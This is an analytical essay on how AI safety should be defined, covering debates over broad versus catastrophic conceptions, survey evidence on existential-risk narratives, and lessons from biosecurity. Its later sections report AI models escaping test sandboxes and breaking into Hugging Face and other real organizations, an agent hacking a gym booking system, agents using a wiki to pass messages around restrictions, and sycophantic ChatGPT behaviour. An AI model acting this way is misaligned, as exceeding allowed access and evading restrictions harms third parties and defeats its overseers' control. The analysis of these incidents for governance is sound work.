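One philosopher asks whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, while a programmer writes software that flags unusual inputs. Their work has little in common except the aim of preventing harm from AI. The engineering conception would exclude the philosopher's work. The catastrophic conception fits the programmer's work badly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe.

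Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that small and large harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, and a researcher who studies only the bomb-making instructions may miss that shared cause.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives some support to a broad definition. Of the 2,182 safety papers it counted, only 28, or 1.3 percent, dealt with catastrophic risk. But 37 percent of the abstracts didn't describe any harm, and the share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11 percent while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Most abstracts described what a model does, such as giving in to an attack, and none named Black communities, whose treatment is the paper's main concern. Researchers may have either harm to people or a catastrophe in mind without mentioning it, so we can't tell from the abstracts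 which aim unites the field.

The harm-reduction conception also excludes some subjects, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept. Suppose a city uses software to assign public housing, and the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. A political philosopher might ask what gives a software company the right to make such decisions, or whether residents deserve an explanation even if it prevents no mistakes. These questions about legitimacy and transparency would often fall outside AI safety, as would much research on whether a particular outcome is harmful or can be measured.

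### Would a broad field prevent more harm?

To support the third premise, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third automatically give some useful projects and experts low priority, so the first should do best at preventing harm.

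They also expect the catastrophic conception to encourage gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a current chatbot, but only one claims the result will hold for much more powerful systems. Under this conception, only that team would be doing AI safety, although the claim is separate from the experiment. Companies could also talk about safety in the distant future while resisting effective rules.

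Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if AI safety is defined broadly, work on preventing catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the first community is assumed to rank projects on their merits. Adopting a broad definition wouldn't make reviewers do this, and they might still favor familiar topics, harms that are easy to measure, or whatever was in the news.

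Comparing broad and narrow definitions also makes exclusion from AI safety look more harmful than it may be. Researchers in AI ethics present work on biased lending at their own conferences, so that work can continue when a safety conference rejects it. Exclusion matters more when the people in charge of "AI safety" control something other fields can't easily replace, such as invitations to a government summit.

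### Reasons for a narrower name

Yudkowsky objects to the broad label because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently." Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, likewise told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

Social harms from AI do differ from catastrophic ones. A bank can compensate someone it unfairly refused a loan, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Researchers also need different methods to study them, since a statistician can compare thousands of loan decisions but has no record of past human extinctions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms. AI could permanently disempower people by undermining democratic processes, for example, which researchers on social harms already study. Their argument is weaker for the risk that an AI turns against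 its makers.

Albergotti compares a broad definition of AI safety to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. The comparison is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but a research field can be broader than an agency. Public health researchers study both smoking and pandemics, and governments still divide enforcement among several bodies.

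A broad definition also raises a more practical concern about politics. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee in March 2024 told Albergotti that such a definition grouped political subjects such as content moderation with less political ones such as bioweapons. The fear was that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI." Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, already thought people were deliberately confusing AI safety with "woke AI" to promote diversity programs.

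David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests have used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He isn't sure how well this has worked.

The British case is ambiguous. Officials excluded bias from the renamed institute's work, yet funding for alignment grew, so hostility toward one subject did not end support for the others. A supporter of the narrow definition could reply that alignment kept its support only because the institute had dropped bias.

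A narrow definition has opponents too. In a letter to readers during the February 2025 Paris summit, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complained that the Bletchley summit had wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears" (*The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*). Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that work on several issues in the broad definition, such as young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, has some support in both parties.

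A broad definition of AI safety might help even people who fear human extinction from AI to gain public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

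Specialists in extinction risk still need a term for their own problem. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their subject respectable, by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but the term became too vague for them. Some popularized "existential safety," which appears in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a paper on how AI could lead to human extinction. Others preferred "alignment." A researcher recently told Krueger that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff," and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

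Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But their definition doesn't rule out a named specialty within a broader field, as cardiology is within medicine.

### When "safety" turns politics into auditing

Some critics who care most about present harms don't want to call them safety problems. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American research organization, agrees that AI should be safe. But he fears that under a broad safety label, standards, audits and reporting requirements will replace arguments about power.

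Chen draws a parallel with the work of political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration promised to protect Black Americans from white mobs, which it described as a right to safety from "lawless violence." Murakawa argues that this phrase made lawful violence seem legitimate. The aim shifted from ending violence to modernizing the police, and many reformers could argue only about whether the system followed fair procedures.

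Suppose a union objects that software tracking warehouse workers' every movement gives the employer too much control. A safety auditor might find that the software is equally accurate for everyone and causes no injuries, but the audit would not address the union's complaint.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, also find the prevailing technical agenda inadequate, but they want AI safety to include threats to human rights, social justice and democracy, while Chen wants people concerned about such harms to resist that label.

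Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power often don't fit the language of harm, which supports part of Chen's case. The laws passed since then also fit his prediction. SB 53's duties, for example, are mostly procedural. But legislators often regulate companies through procedural duties whatever they call the subject, so the word "safety" may have had little effect.

### What counts as harm, and what causes it?

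A definition based on harm is only as clear as the word "harm." Safety engineers have traditionally focused on physical damage. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of York, proposes adding psychological harm but not systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

Fearnley and colleagues' main reason for including distress but not systemic harms is practical. Engineers can adapt their risk assessment methods to distress, for which psychologists have tests and data. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so nobody can find them just by testing a model's outputs. The researchers also worry that including these harms would stretch safety engineering to cover almost everything undesirable.

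One example of the method is its use on a chatbot that abuses its users. An engineer puts the abusive output in the middle of a diagram. On the left, the engineer lists its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and measures to prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts. On the right, the engineer lists the consequences, including psychological harm, and measures to limit them, such as a cap on how much each person can use the chatbot.

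Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly enough to include frustration, but they consider a chatbot unsafe only if the overall risk is unacceptable. They regard safe AI as one part of ethical AI, which also has to avoid social, cultural, political and economic harms.

The boundary between psychological and structural harm is hard to maintain. One of the paper's examples is Dora, a program that talks to British patients by telephone. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. That harm is psychological, but its cause, a change in how a hospital divides its work, looks structural. A woman who never learns that biased software rejected her loan application may feel no distress, so the psychological category might not cover her case.

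Other researchers have tried to define harm mathematically. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes a description of the concept as a "Frankensteinian jumble" and argues that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack people's informal understanding. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests that an event harms a person if its outcome is worse for them than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

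Choosing the default is difficult. Suppose a bank offers a Black customer a loan at 9 percent interest and offers white customers with the same finances 7 percent. The bank could have offered her 7 percent, so a better alternative existed. If the default is no loan, she is probably better off than the default and the bank hasn't harmed her. If the default is what a similar white customer gets, the bank has harmed her. The formula makes this disagreement precise but doesn't determine which default is right.

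Ng objects to the term "AI safety" for a different reason. He thinks AI itself is neither safe nor unsafe, so he prefers the term "responsible AI," though he too wants to stop deepfake pornography, addictive applications and other harmful uses. Nobody talks about "laptop safety," he writes, since the danger depends on what people do with the laptop. A badly built airplane, by contrast, can crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

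This is a useful test, but some AI systems look more like the airplane. An update to the model, not careless users, made OpenAI's ChatGPT overly flattering. Several companies have also disclosed that models went beyond their test environments. "Responsible AI" covers misuse well, but it may divert attention from faults that a careful user can't avoid.

### Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

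One of the main arguments against defining AI safety by catastrophe is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and disputes it. Roytburg and Miller call the underlying fear "deferred justice," in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks.

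*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. It examines whether talk of extinction caused each effect and whether the effect draws attention from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for much of the investment. But according to the paper, executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms.

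Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1: 3,000 Americans
- Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- Study 3: 4,800 Americans

One experiment tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike. Participants then rated different outcomes. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have worried less about immediate harms than the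 control group did.

The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 of 5 (clear) | – | +0.25 of 5 (clear); +0.31 of 10 (not clear) |
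| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 of 5 (clear) | – | +0.12 of 5 and +0.14 of 10 (not clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 of 10 (not clear) | +0.07 of 10 (not clear) |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | – | −0.42 of 10 (borderline) | +0.11 of 10 (not clear) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm, the lower impact rating in Study 2, suggests that the headlines distracted people from such harm. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. In Study 3, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

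This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems.

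The experiments didn't test funders, legislators or researchers, who face sharper trade-offs than people taking a survey. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation has to divide its budget between them, and a doctoral student can write only one thesis at a time. Reading five headlines also influences people much less than working for years in a field with particular priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulation are still open questions.

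British officials put extreme risks on the agenda of the Bletchley summit and left discrimination to other processes, so the narrow focus displaced a present harm at that meeting. To find out whether it did so more widely, we would need to know whether those processes lost money or attention afterwards. A researcher could also test for displacement by asking legislators' staff to divide a fixed budget among AI harms after half of them had read a briefing on extinction.

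### Separate names, shared institutions and stated priorities

Several writers want closer cooperation without treating all the problems as the same. Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write separately, suggest joint conference tracks, mixed panels of reviewers, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also want tests that combine the two fields' concerns. For example, a test might require a model to resist users' attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups of people fairly.

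Testing a chatbot for both attacks and unfair treatment could reveal problems that separate tests miss. If a company makes its chatbot refuse more requests, the chatbot may stop more attacks but also turn away more innocent questions written in a particular dialect. A safety team that measures only attacks might report progress without noticing the wrongly refused questions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to go further, with shared conferences for both subjects and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies. They don't discuss the risk that, if teams merge, the group with more money or status may set everyone's priorities. Joint tests and review panels seem a better place to start because they are easier to reverse.

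In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) proposes broad conferences and summits with specialized panels, plus smaller events on single subjects such as fairness. At Bletchley, one panel could have discussed loss of control while another discussed discrimination. Hung admits that too many panels would stretch people's attention and resources. He also doesn't say which subjects would reach the main session, where political leaders are most likely to be listening.

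In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) prefers a broad field with specific tasks. She would require basic safeguards for AI in sensitive uses, create a confidential database of near misses like aviation's, and fund both expert bodies to audit models and open-source tools to monitor them. She wants the field to keep considering catastrophes, but thinks that treating extinction as the main subject sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems and can make lawmakers suspect that the risks are science fiction.

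Kasirzadeh answers the objection that present-day fixes won't work on a superintelligent AI by arguing that safety engineering has always developed gradually, as early aircraft inspections did. This is persuasive for harms that begin with small failures, since a database of near misses could reveal them early. It is less persuasive for a disaster without warning signs, or for an extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it the way aviation regulators learned from crashes.

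A broad field would still need priorities, and experts don't agree on them. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent, centralization of power by 23.5 percent, and disinformation by 22.1 percent. Random choices among the 24 areas would have given each about 12.5 percent, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

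These answers also don't divide neatly into catastrophes and social harms, so two rival fields would seem to match experts' fears poorly, but researchers in a single broad field can't be expected to agree on priorities either. A funder that adopts the broad definition could publish the share of its budget that goes to each kind of harm. If 90 percent went to catastrophic risks, a researcher who studies biased lending would know her chances before she applied, and critics could challenge that share directly.

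## How far does the history of biology apply to AI?

AI safety and biosecurity share a concern that an AI system might help someone make a dangerous germ. This was one of the first risks that governments and AI companies tested for. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added precautions aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls these protections AI Safety Level 3, a name loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

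In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the evidence did not justify so much attention to biological risk from AI. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The earliest had no comparison group using only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant advantage from AI. In the fourth, a company reported "minor uplift" from its own test but gave too little detail to judge the result. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also pointed out that an attacker with a plan still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

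Later experiments support the point about laboratory skill better than the reassurance about what chatbots know. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

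A study in a real laboratory had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

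A November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. It looked at one task that begins with a choice people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 of them had used a combination that could work. The others had often followed bad advice from the AI. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, which is a good reason to expect newer models to help more, although only another trial with people in a laboratory would show how much.

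Peppin and colleagues also judged specialized biological design tools too limited to be an immediate danger. Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have since used AI to produce new viruses. The 2024 conclusion is no longer reliable for either kind of system.

### Adding accidents to a debate about misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists "biological misuse" as one of seven areas of harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the five biology cases, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported weapons development. But biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz told her that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work had any connection to a weapons program. Some of the scientists hid their location to get around Anthropic's restrictions. They may have wanted secrecy, or just the best tool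 for their research.

A company that can't tell what a user intends may do better to ask whether the user can work safely. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a proposal from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a similar approach. It argues that the debate has concentrated on deliberate misuse, while AI will probably lead to more accidents by letting more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Its particular concern is "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, whose aims are harmless or unclear but who work at the edge of the usual safety rules.

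Suppose a small company uses AI to plan work with a germ it has never handled. A test for misuse would ask whether the AI would help a terrorist. It would not reveal that the company has no safety officer. GovAI's four priorities are meant to catch problems like this:

- require proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities
- set up a central registry of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology
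- have insurers, funders and investors check biosafety standards
- write containment standards for automated laboratories, including when an experiment must stop for review

The access rule could reach laboratories that federal biosafety rules miss, because an AI company can refuse a customer no matter who funds the research. It could also apply at the design stage, which the July 2026 policy on dangerous research mostly exempts. But it would need most AI companies to take part. Gounder reports that when Claude refused one group's request, the group took the request to another model with weaker safeguards.

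Pannu and colleagues want tests of biological AI to begin with abilities that could lead to pandemics. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to common, less serious accidents. GovAI agrees that laboratory accidents are usually less severe than deliberate attacks, and says biosafety should not replace measures against catastrophic misuse. The two proposals set different priorities, but they would compete for money and staff more than they contradict each other.

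### Where the comparison fails

Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between the two fields matter more than the similarities. Germs attack bodies, which have evolved defenses and which researchers understand increasingly well. AI can do harm through computers, courts, politics and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it. Biology also has a weapons treaty, laboratory standards and compulsory disease reporting. Manheim wrote that no organization existed to receive reports about AI. That is out of date, because California now requires such reports.

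He also mentions a difference in incentives that gets less attention. Biologists tend to accept precautions because the precautions protect them, since a careless microbiologist may be the first to fall ill. An engineer faces no such health risk when their model breaks into another company's computers.

In the comments, a reader objected that an analogy can only be good or bad for a particular claim. Manheim partly agreed. He accepted specific comparisons, such as that countries may pursue both AI and biological weapons without appreciating the dangers, but strongly opposed the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they do pathogens. The reader's standard seems right, and some parts of the history of biology meet it more easily than others.

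The lessons of biological containment apply only partly to AI. The Asilomar principle of matching containment to hazard still makes sense. But a germ, though it can mutate, has no goals and does not look for a way out, so the people who design filters and air locks don't have to anticipate a plan. An AI agent with a task to finish may search for a gap in its containment, and a barrier that has held for years against one model may fail against the next.

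Biology's lists of approved users would be hard to apply to AI. Few people need the anthrax bacterium, so the US government can check everyone with access to it. General-purpose AI has many uses, and companies sell it to the public. A government could register the few companies that train frontier models, but not everyone who uses them.

The source of the money matters even more. NIH could govern gene research through its grants because it paid for so much of the work. Companies pay for most frontier AI, so conditions on public grants would hardly affect them. The 2002 law is a better model for AI companies than the NIH Guidelines, because the select agent program applies regardless of who pays and covers research as well as finished products. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore see the program as a useful precedent for licensing AI development, though they warn that governments have struggled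 to hire AI experts.

### When an AI agent breaks in uninvited

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the models it was testing hacking challenges in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The models found a way onto the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

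Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

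This is only partly convincing. In one incident, the model recognized that its target was real and continued the attack, while a newer model in another incident stopped. The British AI Security Institute also reported that a Claude model took unauthorized actions online during a separate test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model's internet access was intentional in that test, so an accidental connection can't explain what it did.

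These tests resemble gain-of-function research, since in both cases people create or release a dangerous ability in order to study it and rely on containment to keep it from doing harm. The biological categories fit the result less well. To Hugging Face, the intrusion was a break-in, which is a security matter. To OpenAI, it was an escape from a test, which is a safety matter. Here is how different definitions would probably classify it:

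| Definition | Category | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, or harm nobody intended | Accident | OpenAI, which ran the test |
| Misuse, or harm somebody intended | Not misuse, since nobody wanted a real company attacked | Nobody obvious |
| Engineering conception | Failure of containment | Whoever designed and monitored the test environment |
| Catastrophic conception | Minor harm, but a warning about losing control | The developers who trained the models |
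| Harm-reduction conception | AI harm, whether accidental or not | The definition doesn't settle this |

Calling the breach an accident does not excuse OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff decided the test did not need to stop. A court considering negligence would want to know what the staff understood that day. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) quotes a software company's lawyer who compares the developers, with some hesitation, to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Such an owner does not intend harm but knows the tiger is dangerous.

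Criminal law is harder to apply. Some legal experts told Tucker that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack outsiders. Hugging Face's chief executive wants a way to hold companies accountable but said on July 31 that his company was not suing for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

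Responsibility is even less clear outside a company's own tests. An Australian asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, treated this as an example of misaligned goals and unintended behavior. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists four parties that might be to blame: the user, the developers of the assistant, the company whose model it ran on, and the gym, which had left its system open. The case would barely count as AI safety under the catastrophic conception, but under the engineering conception it is a useful example of the kind of small failure that might precede a large one.

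Biology offers AI companies a practical model for deciding what to report. A laboratory registered for select agents has to report a theft, loss or release whatever the cause, so officials can act before anyone has settled whether it was an accident or a crime. AI companies have less guidance. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange messages and get around restrictions, without breaking into anything. OpenAI said there was no clear industry standard for reporting such behavior, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. A rule that required a report whenever an agent left its intended environment would cover that case even though a rule based on harm would not. NIH's draft takes a similar approach, since it would require reports of possible exposures even if nobody became ill.

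### What caused the shifts of 2001, 2023 and 2025?

American biology turned toward terrorism after 2001, governments took up AI safety in 2023, and Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Definitions, events, money and politics each had some part in these changes:

| Shift | Triggering event | Money | Politics | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Anthrax letters | Most of it came afterwards | Antiterrorism laws after September 11 | The new sense of "biosecurity" was just emerging |
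| 2023 | ChatGPT's success and public warnings, but no disaster | Private grants had already built up a research community | Governments wanted a role in a new technology | People worried about catastrophe had used "AI safety" for years |
| 2025 | No comparable event | Britain's alignment funding grew afterwards | New governments and rivalry over AI | New names and remits followed the change of government |

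The anthrax letters best explain the timing of the 2001 shift, because the idea of regulating possession had been around since 1996 with little effect. Politics explains more of the early rules' content, since they guarded against outsiders even though the likely sender of the letters was an insider. The definition mattered more once research funding arrived, because NIAID's list helped determine which germs the funding went to.

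In 2023, no AI disaster had forced governments to act. Peppin and colleagues think media reports, often featuring prominent executives and think tank leaders, helped put biological risk on the policy agenda. Officials acted before there was strong evidence. The earliest study in their review, published that year, had at most about a dozen students and no comparison group.

ChatGPT's success can explain why governments became interested in AI, but not why they put weapons and loss of control, rather than discrimination, on the Bletchley agenda. The older, catastrophic sense of AI safety explains that choice better, because a group of experts already used the term that way and had proposals ready. But private funders had supported many of those experts, so the effect of the definition is hard to separate from the effect of the money. Comparing Britain with a government that took up AI at the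 same time but had few such advisers would help test this explanation.

Politics explains the 2025 shift best. In January the Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order, ending the reporting requirement for biological models, but Pannu and colleagues note that the American institute remained in place. It did not change its name until June, so the rules changed before the definition did. Party politics alone does not explain the shift, though, because Britain's Labour government had made a similar change in February. Both governments wanted economic growth and national advantage from AI, and "security" suited those aims better than "safety."

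Events became more important again in 2026. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* observes that policymakers often respond to AI risks after a single surprise, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. The clauses on hacking in the June order and the September accord fit this pattern. Even under a broad definition of AI safety, harms that build up slowly, such as job losses or dependence on chatbots, are at a disadvantage because they rarely produce a single event that officials have to respond to.
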